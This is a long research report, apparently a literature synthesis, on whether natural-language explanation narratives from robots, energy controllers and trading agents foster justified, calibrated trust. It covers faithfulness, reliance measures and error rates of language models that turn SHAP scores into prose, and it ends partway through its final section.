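# Do explanations of autonomous decisions build justified trust? Evidence from robots, energy control and algorithmic trading

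## What an explanation narrative is and when trust is justified

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human direction at the moment of acting. Examples include robots that patrol industrial sites, controllers that run heating or balance a power grid, and programs that trade shares. Designers increasingly add a short account in words of why the system did what it did. They hope that people who know the reasons will trust the system, and that their trust will be justified.

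An explanation narrative is an account in ordinary language of why a system took, or recommends, an action. For example, when an inspection robot in an electrical substation stops halfway down a passage and goes back to its dock, the operator's screen might show the message "Turned back because a cable drum is blocking the passage." A home controller that switches the heating on at three in the afternoon, well before anyone gets in, might display "Heating started early because electricity costs more after five o'clock." A trading program that sells a stock might give the explanation "Sold because the price fell below its fifty-day average."

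All three explanations sound sensible, but a reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether there is a drum in the passage, whether the tariff affected the controller's choice, or whether selling was a good idea.

### How the systems decide, and how scores become sentences

Many such systems learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning. The program observes a situation, acts and receives a number called a reward. By trial and error, it shifts its choices towards those that bring the most reward in the long run. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) note in *Why?* that engineers use the method in robotics, finance and smart grids. *Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (2026) reports that a building controller can learn this way without an explicit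 model of the building or precise forecasts.

The trading agent in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) learns from rewards, without being given reasons for its decisions. At each step, it buys one unit of an asset, does nothing, or sells one unit short (sells a borrowed unit in the hope of buying it back at a lower price). Its reward is the next price change, counted as a gain or a loss according to its position. For example, a short sale at 101 euros earns one euro if the price drops to 100. The training doesn't produce reasons either, so when a policy is a neural network, someone has to work out afterwards which parts of the situation mattered.

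Feature attribution, a common tool for that job, scores how much each input pushed a model towards its output. The best-known version, SHAP, treats the inputs as players in a game and applies Lloyd Shapley's 1953 idea for dividing the winnings fairly among them. For each input, it compares the model's output with and without that input, across all combinations of the other inputs, and averages the differences. The scores and a base value add up to the output. *Large Language Model-Based Interpretable Machine Learning Control in Building Energy Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2024) reproduces an example in which the base value is 0.1, the inputs contribute +0.4, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1, and the output is 0.4.

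Few people outside the field can do much with a row of such numbers, so the next step is to turn them into prose. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, present the same decision as a description and as a narrative. A model rates a 22-year-old loan applicant a good credit risk. The amount requested, 3,632 euros, scores 0.13 towards bad risk. The applicant's age scores 0.12 towards good risk, and three smaller factors also favour the applicant. The description lists these scores in order of size. The narrative connects them, explaining that the size of the loan counts against the applicant, age nearly offsets it, and the smaller factors are enough to make the rating good. Cedro and Martens require a narrative to have a continuous structure, cause and effect, fluency and a varied vocabulary. *Fairness in Explainable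 AI Narratives* (2026) uses much the same definition. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, require only a sentence or more of text, and this looser definition better suits the robot's one-line message.

Everything on Cedro and Martens's list is a property of the text. A story could have all four and be false about the model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

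The usual terms for this gap come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. They are most wary of post hoc explanations (those produced by a separate step after the decision) that come from a generator trained on explanations people wrote. Such a generator will sound like a person giving reasons, but the model may not have used those reasons to reach its output.

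An unfaithful sentence can be very hard to spot. Zhang and Chen worked with a simulated office building whose controller forecasts how much cooling the rooms will need. The controller may cool the building early, ahead of a period when the grid needs customers to use less power. Zhang and Chen gave a language model the SHAP scores for one hourly forecast. The language model wrote that outdoor temperature had a negative impact on cooling energy, "suggesting that higher outdoor temperatures require more cooling energy". That is true of buildings, but the score doesn't show it. A negative score means that the temperature at that hour pushed this one forecast below the average, which leaves open what a hotter day would do. Zhang and Chen attribute the explanation to the language model's general knowledge of building physics, which they count as a strength. A building manager would accept the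 sentence whether or not the forecasting model worked that way.

Some narratives are drawn more directly from the decision process. Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation*, describe a library robot that cannot reach a bookshelf. Its software replans the route with each nearby object moved or opened in turn, and identifies the object whose change restores a path. If opening the cabinet works and moving the cart doesn't, the robot asks someone to open the cabinet. The same planner finds the route blocked and supplies the reason, so the explanation is less likely to differ from the actual basis for the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want this tested, because they think claims of built-in transparency need checking like any others.

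A faithful explanation can accompany a bad decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *From Plausible to Actionable*. It also applies to the stock sale, since the program may really have sold because of the fifty-day average, and that may be a poor rule. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that is meant to highlight the words behind each of its outputs, but instead highlights random words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Every explanation is false, yet users would catch more errors with them than without them. Faithfulness and usefulness therefore need separate tests.

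Explanations also differ in how much of an agent's behaviour they cover. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. The messages about the drum, the tariff and the stock each cover one action. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* explains the whole of the trading agent's complicated policy by replacing it with a weighted sum of the inputs, which a market expert can read and which still turned a profit. Mishra and colleagues distinguish questions about a single choice ("why this action?" and "why not that one?") from questions about the agent's general behaviour ("when does the agent do this?"). An operator looking at a stalled robot needs the single choice explained, while a company deciding whether to buy twenty of the robots needs to know how they generally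 behave.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is behaviour: accepting what the system does, overriding it, or handing it the task. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions and then actions, but other factors can also affect whether trust leads to reliance. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and a householder may distrust the heating controller but never get round to overriding it.

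Researchers mostly measure trust by questionnaire, and the answers predict behaviour only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants' questionnaire scores correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed an AI's advice. The scores therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, so a rise in scores is weak evidence that they will act differently.

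A system's trustworthiness is how well it does its task, whatever anyone believes about it. People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the automatic navigation failed. They also recall paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness, so a designer should sometimes want trust to fall. Sanneman and Shah (2020) say in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* that explanations should bring trust into line with what the robot can do, and that more trust is not a goal in itself.

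Trust may still be calibrated only by luck. Suppose the substation robot is very reliable and its operator trusts it because its messages are well written. The operator's trust matches the robot's trustworthiness, but the operator would have trusted an unreliable robot just as much if it had written the same messages. Justified trust is calibrated trust that rests on good evidence of trustworthiness.

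Much of the argument about explanations depends on the difference between knowing how good a system is on average and knowing whether it is right this time. Cancro and colleagues describe an agent that scored 99% in testing and a supervisor who must now accept or override one of its recommendations. The supervisor cannot tell from the score whether this is the one case in a hundred that the agent gets wrong, or even whether the case resembles those in the test. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for trust that follows a system's ability from function to function and moment to moment. In Sanneman and Shah's example, a vehicle has learned from plenty of motorway driving and very little city driving. The number of miles between failures is useful to someone choosing a car, but a driver who has just left the motorway needs to know to pay attention now.

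### Counting right and wrong decisions separately

Researchers can measure whether people distinguish a system's good decisions from its bad ones. Each decision is right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **User rejects** | Underreliance | Appropriate override |

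The table gives the share of right decisions that the user accepts, which should be high, and the share of wrong decisions that the user accepts, which should be low. A user cannot achieve both by becoming more trusting or more suspicious of every decision, which is why *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats appropriate reliance as harder to measure than reliance.

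In an invented example, a system makes 100 decisions, of which 80 are right. The same user judges them first without a narrative and then with one. Final accuracy is the number of right decisions the user accepts plus the number of wrong ones the user rejects, assuming that rejecting a wrong decision corrects the error.

| | Right decisions accepted (of 80) | Wrong decisions accepted (of 20) | Final accuracy (of 100) |
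|---|---|---|---|
| Without narrative | 60 (75%) | 10 (50%) | 70 |
| With narrative | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 74 |

The narrative improves the usual measures even though the user no longer tells right decisions from wrong ones. The user accepts 90 decisions instead of 70, a questionnaire would probably show higher trust, and accuracy rises by four points. But the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong decisions falls from 25 points to zero, so the user might as well reject one decision in ten at random. Accepting every decision unread would have given 80% accuracy.

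Accuracy rose only because the system is good. Write *p* for the share of its decisions that are right, *a* for the share of right decisions accepted and *b* for the share of wrong ones accepted. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

With the rates in the table, the narrative helps as long as *p* is above roughly 73%. If the system is right only half the time, accuracy is 62.5% without the narrative and 50% with it. These accuracy figures count all mistakes equally. At *p* = 80%, the narrative prevents 12 wrongful rejections and adds 8 wrongful acceptances, so it still leaves the user worse off if accepting a bad decision does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A narrative that led the user to accept 72 right decisions and only 4 wrong ones would bring accuracy to 88%.

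Real experiments can look like this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations in ordinary language to AI advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people separate correct advice from incorrect. A reader who saw only the overall score could easily have drawn that conclusion. Overall scores such as final accuracy are common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found that 16 of them measured final accuracy, more than used any other measure.

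As Raees and Papangelis also discuss, the four cells don't show whether someone who accepts a right decision judged it well or already held the same opinion. In many experiments, people therefore give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Where it has these first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) computes the two acceptance rates only over cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. This works for advice, but less well for a robot that has already turned round, since its operator may have had no opinion about the passage until the message appeared.

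Someone has to decide what "right" means. This is fairly easy for the robot, because it depends only on whether the drum blocks the passage. For the heating, it depends on how the household weighs a warm hallway against the bill. The stock sale is the hardest to judge. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* uses a reward rule that counts a sale just before a price rise as a mistake, but a sound trading rule will lose money on many individual trades, so one price movement is weak evidence about the rule.

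### Who reads the explanation

The value of a narrative depends on what its reader can compare it with. The bystander next to the library robot can see the cabinet and open it. The operator of the substation robot works elsewhere and has a camera feed, a map and the records of earlier rounds. If the camera points the wrong way, the operator has only the message about the drum to rely on.

Operators of large buildings and power grids have load readings, price schedules and forecasts, so they can confirm within a minute that the grid operator expects a shortage at five. A householder can look up the tariff and feel the radiator, but the bill arrives weeks later and doesn't show what the month would have cost under a different schedule.

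In trading, a retail investor is a private person investing their own savings, perhaps through a robo-adviser, an online service whose program recommends or manages investments. This investor can check that the price is below its fifty-day average, but may not be able to judge whether that is a reason to sell. A professional trader can test the rule against ten years of prices and knows what else was happening in the market that morning. *TradingAgents* (2024), a trading framework that runs on language models, is meant for such professionals. It records its decisions in plain language so that traders can adjust the system, and the paper presents this as a clear advance in explainability. The log is easier to read than a neural network, but that doesn't make it a faithful account of how the system reached its decisions.

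Expertise also changes what people find convincing. In a medical example from Herrewijnen and colleagues, an explanation's technical vocabulary may impress a lay reader, while a doctor notices that its reasoning is wrong. But expertise in the task does not show someone how the program works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The trader can find out that the fifty-day rule is bad and still not know whether the program used it.

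Few experiments test these readers. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to their own knowledge or money.

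## The argument that knowing a system's reasons justifies trust

Designers hope that operators, householders and traders will all judge a system better once they know its reasons. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, make the case for robots. They use "justified trust" for people's confidence in a robot that can do what they expect and that tells them enough to understand its behaviour. They want this to replace blind trust. For a narrative to bring that about, four things have to be true:

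1. The narrative gives the system's real reasons.
2. The user understands them.
3. Understanding them lets the user foresee where the system will succeed and where it will fail.
4. The user trusts the system more where it will succeed and less where it will fail.

Suppose the operator of the substation robot reads its messages for a month. The robot has turned back for a drum, a ladder and a trolley, and according to each message, the floor-level scanner detected the object. The operator works out, without waiting for a collision, that the robot will probably miss a cable hanging at head height, and watches the camera feed more closely wherever there is overhead work. But if the messages were wrong about the scanner, or the operator misread them, the operator might trust the robot just as much without good reason.

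### The case for reasons

Lee and See name three things on which people can base their trust in a system. Performance is what the system does and how well. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for and whether people are using it for that. Sanneman and Shah illustrate each with a statement about a factory robot. For performance, the robot places 90% of items correctly. For process, it picks objects from a pre-programmed schedule and cannot move anything else. For purpose, it can lift parts of up to 10 kilograms but cannot sense whether a person is in its workspace.

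A narrative with a "because" in it mostly describes process, and the factory example shows what that can add. The 90% figure combines all the jobs, but a worker can learn from the sentence about the schedule that the robot will fail with an unscheduled part, even if nobody has ever given it one. That sentence still omits the fact that matters most to the worker's safety, as would an explanation of any single lift.

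Reasons might also persuade people without informing them. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, an operator who trusts a reliable robot only because its messages are well written has calibrated but unwarranted trust. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction.

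On this account, people can gain warranted trust in a system from its behaviour, as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, or from its reasoning, as they trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. Trust based on reasoning requires that the user understand how the model really reasons and that this reasoning match what the user already considers good reasoning. A small decision tree is easy to read, but someone who has no idea how an expert would decide learns little from it about whether to trust the model.

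Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues also give an example in which an explanation is more useful than an accuracy score. A model's yes-or-no verdicts are right half the time, no better than chance, but an explanation reveals that it does much better on some cases than on others. With invented numbers, suppose a credit model is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and assesses equal numbers of each. A loan officer who knows only the overall score should ignore the model, but one who knows the pattern can accept its verdicts on salaried applicants, reverse its verdicts on self-employed ones, and be right 90% of the time.

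They also propose a test of whether trust is warranted. Researchers measure people's trust, make the system worse or better, and measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The participants must have something to lose, because without risk there is no trust to measure. That rules out much research. Of seven datasets that researchers often use to study explanations of language models, only two or three involve enough effort and risk.

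### Getting the real reasons and understanding them

A separate program usually produces the explanation, and Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask why anyone should believe that program. It may leave out important variables or group cases misleadingly. A doctor who sees its heat map believes that the map shows how the diagnostic system works, but to justify that belief, the doctor would need an explanation of the explaining program, and so on. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency moves the problem of justification to the explaining program without solving it.

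People can test an explainer without explaining it, which weakens this argument. They can change the input named in the narrative and see whether the decision changes, or compare the narrative with the system's records. But someone who trusts an explainer because it passed such tests relies on its track record. Sanneman and Shah accept this when they ask designers to report how well a robot explains its decisions separately from how well it makes them.

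Readers can also think they have understood something when they haven't. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then explained in writing, step by step, how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings dropped, first among 16 Yale graduate students and then in larger groups of undergraduates. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found less of it, or none, for facts, procedures such as baking, and film plots, so the participants were not overconfident about everything.

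Chromik and colleagues (2021) found something similar with AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They gave explanations based on SHAP scores to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online, none of them technical specialists. Participants felt they understood the model less well after the researchers tested their understanding. Someone who only reads a message about the tariff doesn't get tested in this way.

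Even people who discover that they understand something less well than they thought may not change their minds. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications of well-known experiments on political policies, with about 1,050 participants in total. As in the original experiments, people who had to explain how a policy worked then said they understood it less well than they had thought. However, their opinions did not become more moderate, which the original experiments had found.

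### From understanding to foresight

The best example of how knowing a system's reasons helps people predict its failures comes from medicine. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, describes a model that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays and did very well in testing. Its positive and negative training images came from different collections, and it had partly learned to tell the collections apart. Explanations of its output highlighted irrelevant areas, such as the space above the patient's shoulders. Anyone who saw this could predict that the model would probably do worse at a hospital that positions its patients differently. DeGrave and colleagues, whose work Vandenburgh draws on, checked the prediction with images that combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of Covid patients, and the model did worse on them.

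But the people who gained this foresight were researchers with time to build new images. A doctor with one X-ray and a highlighted patch is much less able to gain it. An explanation that looks bad can also be a false alarm. Vandenburgh describes a small program that must determine whether a number *x* is 0 or 1, and that also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is also 0 or 1. It computes *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs "1" if *z* is above 0.5. When both numbers are 1, a faithful explanation would list *y* as a factor, which would worry a careful reader. Yet the program is never wrong, because *z* is 0 when *x* is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when *x* is 1.

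Readers may also go wrong by treating an explanation of the system as an explanation of the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two models that track a phenomenon perfectly, only one of which shares the phenomenon's structure. Suppose the phenomenon is the load on a power grid. An engineer who treats a faithful explanation of either model as an account of the grid will form a true belief if the model shares that structure and a false one if it does not. She cannot tell which belief she has formed from the models' accuracy or the explanations' faithfulness. She can still use both forecasts, but she could make a serious mistake if she used the explanation to decide what to change on the grid.

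### How far trust should move, and how far it does

Suppose a user does everything right and adjusts trust exactly as the evidence requires. How much should one convincing narrative add? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let 0.8 be the chance that an action is right before anyone reads the narrative. Write *c* for the share of right actions that come with a convincing narrative and *w* for the share of wrong ones that do. Then

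P(right, given a convincing narrative) = 0.8*c* / (0.8*c* + 0.2*w*).

If *c* and *w* are both 0.9, an action with a convincing narrative has a 0.72/0.90, or 80%, chance of being right, which is the same as without the narrative. If *c* is 0.9 and *w* is 0.3, the chance is 0.72/0.78, or about 92%. In a hundred actions, the second system gives convincing narratives for 72 right actions and 6 wrong ones, and unconvincing narratives for 8 right actions and 14 wrong ones. An action with an unconvincing narrative therefore has only a 36% chance of being right. Much of the benefit comes from these unconvincing narratives, and a designer who polishes every narrative until it persuades will remove them.

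A system can easily have good reasons for a wrong action. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a program that classes a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most. The highlighted phrases are full of praise, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, so the classification is wrong.

A user can also reason correctly from a mistaken estimate of *w*. Someone who assumes that bad decisions produce bad explanations 70% of the time will be 92% confident in actions that are right only 80% of the time. Finding the true figure requires collecting decisions that turned out wrong and counting how many of their explanations would have convinced this kind of user.

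Some psychologists doubt that people weigh reasons in this way. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reported three field experiments on how people respond to requests. In the best-known one, an experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush) and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

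| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages to copy | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages to copy | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the request was for five pages, but it had no effect when the request was for twenty. Writers who cite the study for the power of "because" often leave out the twenty-page result. The groups were also small, with about 15 people each for the five-page request, so 93% against 60% means roughly 14 people against 9. According to *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, the study has more than 1,500 citations, some of them quite uncritical and in applied journals.

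Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the photocopier set-up with different reasons. In her first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the reason was something the person asking could have controlled, so they must have listened to the reason itself. The two papers together suggest that people may let an empty reason pass when little depends on it and pay more attention when more does. A message about tonight's heating is closer to the five-page request, and a message about selling someone's pension fund is closer to the twenty-page one. Neither paper tested machines, so this is only a guess that needs checking.

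### Trusting the record instead

If a narrative is only as good as the track record of the program that wrote it, one might skip the narrative and rely on the system's own track record. The philosopher Alvin Goldman held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) applied this idea to computer simulations, calling it computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medicine, imagining a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff may justifiably trust a dose because the program is reliable, even though nobody can follow its calculations. Doctors already use MRI scanners that they cannot fully explain.

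Developers gather evidence of a program's reliability by comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data. They also check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a by-product of some simplification, look at how well similar methods have performed, and ask experts.

Reliabilists require more than a high accuracy score. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists built in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They measured its accuracy at about 95%. Durán denies that anyone could justifiably believe its verdicts, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, which the network had no information about. He defines reliability as a propensity to be right across a suitable range of cases, and treats past scores as one sign of it.

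Durán also uses the network to argue against transparency, arguing that the functions that produced a verdict can't also justify it. But the example seems to support transparency. Anyone who reads that the network relies on the curve of a person's mouth will know that something is badly wrong, and Durán grants in a footnote that a defender of explanations could say this. Durán and Jongsma also count transparency among the factors that make a system more reliable, and object only to relying on it alone.

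A more practical limit of the record is that it leaves the person on shift unsure about the current output, as the 99% score left the supervisor in Cancro and colleagues' example. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) extends reliabilism to teams of one person and one AI system, and grants that performance figures leave these teams with the same uncertainty. Fok and Weld add that someone who always defers to whichever party has the better record will never do better than that party.

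### When conditions change

Vandenburgh's main objection to relying on a system's record is that the record holds only for conditions like those that produced it. He imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for Covid. At a hospital with almost no SARS patients, the detector has an excellent record. At a hospital with many, even a correct positive result is unsafe to believe, because the patient could easily have had SARS and received the same result. Durán concedes that a system may be reliable only locally, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its advice matched the judgement of local doctors.

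Dangerous conditions in grids and markets are rare. Suppose a grid controller has run for 3,000 days without a bad decision, and a certain combination of faults occurs about once in thirty years. The chance that the controller has encountered that combination is roughly one in four, so its record is almost no evidence of how it would perform if the faults occurred. The same is true of a trading program that has made money through eight years of rising prices but has never operated during a sharp fall in the market.

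A system's reason for a decision may still apply in conditions that its track record doesn't cover. The explanation "Sold because the price fell below its fifty-day average" is as true in a crash as on any other day. A professional trader who reads it can work out that the program will sell only after the price has dropped, and may suspect that other programs with the same rule will all sell at once. But the trader infers this mostly from knowledge of markets, so a retail investor without that knowledge gets no warning from the same explanation.

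Reliabilists can also answer that the system should be tested under the rare conditions before they occur. Ferrario and colleagues ask for stress tests of foreseeable changes, and they count past success as strong evidence only if it holds up across time, changes in the data and updates to the system. Engineers can simulate only the faults that someone has thought of, such as a double fault. Vandenburgh likewise asks only that a system withstand the changes its users can expect to meet, so both sides would run many of the same tests. He argues that testers who know what the system responds to will know where to look.

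### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld reject the argument that knowing a system's reasons justifies trust, but for a different reason. They think an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the user verify the answer. In their main example, a program answers that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path takes a long search, but following the drawn one takes seconds, so the user can accept the good answers and spend time only on the bad ones.

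Small changes to the puzzle show how exact the requirement is. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, one path doesn't help, because the user would still have to find the other two. Showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough. In the original puzzle, if the path shown runs through a wall, the user can tell that it is wrong but not whether another path exists.

Verification can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images correctly 80% of the time alone and gets help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every correct answer the AI gives, the two together are right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), which no degree of trust in the AI's general ability could achieve.

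Fok and Weld tabulate 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. In 21, including a task of predicting stock prices, the explanation didn't let people verify the AI's answer, and the person and the AI together failed to beat the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair beat both. In the other three, the pair beat both with or without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations count as verifiable after the results were published, so it is better as an illustration than as a test. Later experiments have directly varied how much effort checking takes.

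If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. A made-up reason is better than the system's real one if only the made-up reason lets the user confirm the answer. They limit this claim to people deciding case by case, and accept that faithful explanations may help those who debug or audit a system.

The thesis has different implications for the three messages at the start of this report. "A cable drum is blocking the passage" is easy to verify if the robot attaches a photograph. The householder and the investor can confirm only the stated reason, the tariff or the price average, but may feel that they have checked the decision itself.

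### Where the views disagree

The views imply different results both when researchers add narratives to a system that is sometimes wrong and when they replace the true narratives with fluent false ones.

| | Right decisions | Wrong decisions | With fluent but false narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasons justify trust** | Users accept more | Users accept fewer | The benefit disappears |
| **A track record is enough** | Little change for users who have a good record to go by | Little change | Still little change |
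| **Verification does the work** | Users accept more if they can check the answer | Users accept fewer if they can check the answer | The benefit survives if the answer is still easy to check |
| **Any reason persuades** | Users accept more | Users accept more | Users accept just as many |

Higher trust on a questionnaire is consistent with both the first row and the last. Measuring whether people accept the system's wrong decisions can distinguish the two, but not in experiments that only use a system that works well.

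Another test is to change the conditions. People who have learned a system's reasons on ordinary days should recognize an unusual day it can't handle sooner than people who know only its track record. If they don't, the strongest argument for relying on reasons rather than track records fails, at least for those people. The photocopier results suggest varying the stakes too, since empty reasons should lose their effect as mistakes become more serious.

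Fok and Weld raise a problem for all such tests. A lender may receive the same advice about two loan applicants who look identical on paper, and then one repays and the other defaults. Scoring by outcomes counts following the advice as right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead score people on whether they relied on whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgement or the system's. The two methods rarely give different results in a maze but often do in a market, so a trading experiment needs either a large number of decisions from each participant or a planted error that a competent trader would recognise before the price moves.

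## Checking narratives against what the system did

Researchers can test the first step of the argument, that a narrative gives the system's real reasons, without recruiting participants. They compare the narrative with a record that the narrative's writer did not produce, such as a log of actions, a table of SHAP scores or a list of completed trades. The likely errors depend on whether software builds the narrative from a log or a plan, turns attribution scores into prose, or has a language model describe its own action or another program's.

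### Sentences built from logs and plans

Some agents store their reasons in a form that other software can read. In the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, the program keeps a list of what it treats as true, its goals and the plans it has committed to. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that narrates such an agent's log. A logger records each event, such as a new observation, a changed belief, a goal created or dropped, or an action that started, finished or failed. A second program writes a sentence for each event. To explain an event, this program selects the earlier events that count as causes.

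Users can choose how much detail they get. The version for programmers uses the terms of the agent's programming language and traces each event to the nearest goal. The version for designers leaves out the code and traces an action to an intention, and the intention to a goal. A version for end users, which is the one an operator would want, would describe passages, drums and docks. Yan, Burattini and colleagues demonstrate a prototype of the first two versions on an example and leave the third for later work.

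A narrative built this way is unlikely to include an action the system didn't take. Its causal links are less reliable, because they come from a rule that the developers chose, and the two versions use different rules. The log also contains the agent's beliefs, true or not. If the substation robot's scanner mistakes a shadow for a drum, the message about the drum accurately reports the robot's false belief.

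Accurate narratives of this kind can also be nearly unreadable. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) tried to make them easier to read in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of the things in a domain and the relations between them, which lets software draw conclusions by logic. In their laboratory, a robot arm and one person inspected a tray of 12 computer-drive cases, and the robot passed a case to the person whenever it was unsure. The researchers ran the task 18 times. For each run, they stored the number of inspections, the total time, and a "cost" equal to the number of times the robot was unsure.

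Comparing every run with every other gave 153 pairs. An existing algorithm wrote a comparison of each pair at three levels of detail, using only facts from the ontology. A language model then rewrote each comparison, with instructions to make it shorter and easier to understand while keeping the meaning.

| Level of detail | Average words before | Average words after | Similarity to the original (maximum 1) |
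|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 | 105 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 0.79 |

The rewrites at levels 2 and 3 also scored much better on a standard readability formula. One 941-word rewrite failed badly and was even harder to read than its 4,876-word original.

The similarity scores can't establish that the meaning survived, although Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues take them as evidence that it did. The scores compare how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring common words such as "and". "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so swapping one for the other would get a perfect score. It would be better to check each fact. The example in the paper passes that test, since the language model kept all six numbers and attached them to the right runs. But a reader still wouldn't learn from it that "costs 3" means the robot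 was unsure three times during the run.

### Attribution scores turned into prose

Many controllers have no list of goals or beliefs to narrate, so engineers use SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a decision. Saulières lists applications to cranes, traffic lights and the emergency control of power systems. To produce a narrative, software computes the scores for one decision, ranks them by size and gives the top few to a language model, along with the input values and instructions on style. The language model then writes a paragraph.

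This kind of narrative is fairly easy to check against the table of scores. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a second language model extracts the rank, direction and value that the paragraph gives for each input. The system compares these with the table and sends corrections to the model that wrote the paragraph.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* measures the same three things in narratives by five language models. Each model explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, using the three inputs with the largest scores. The error rates are averages over four datasets.

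| Language model | Wrong value | Wrong direction | Wrong rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 1.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.2% | 5.6% | 9.4% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 5.0% | 10.3% | 19.5% |
| ministral-14b | 7.1% | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 4.5% | 28.8% | 27.5% |

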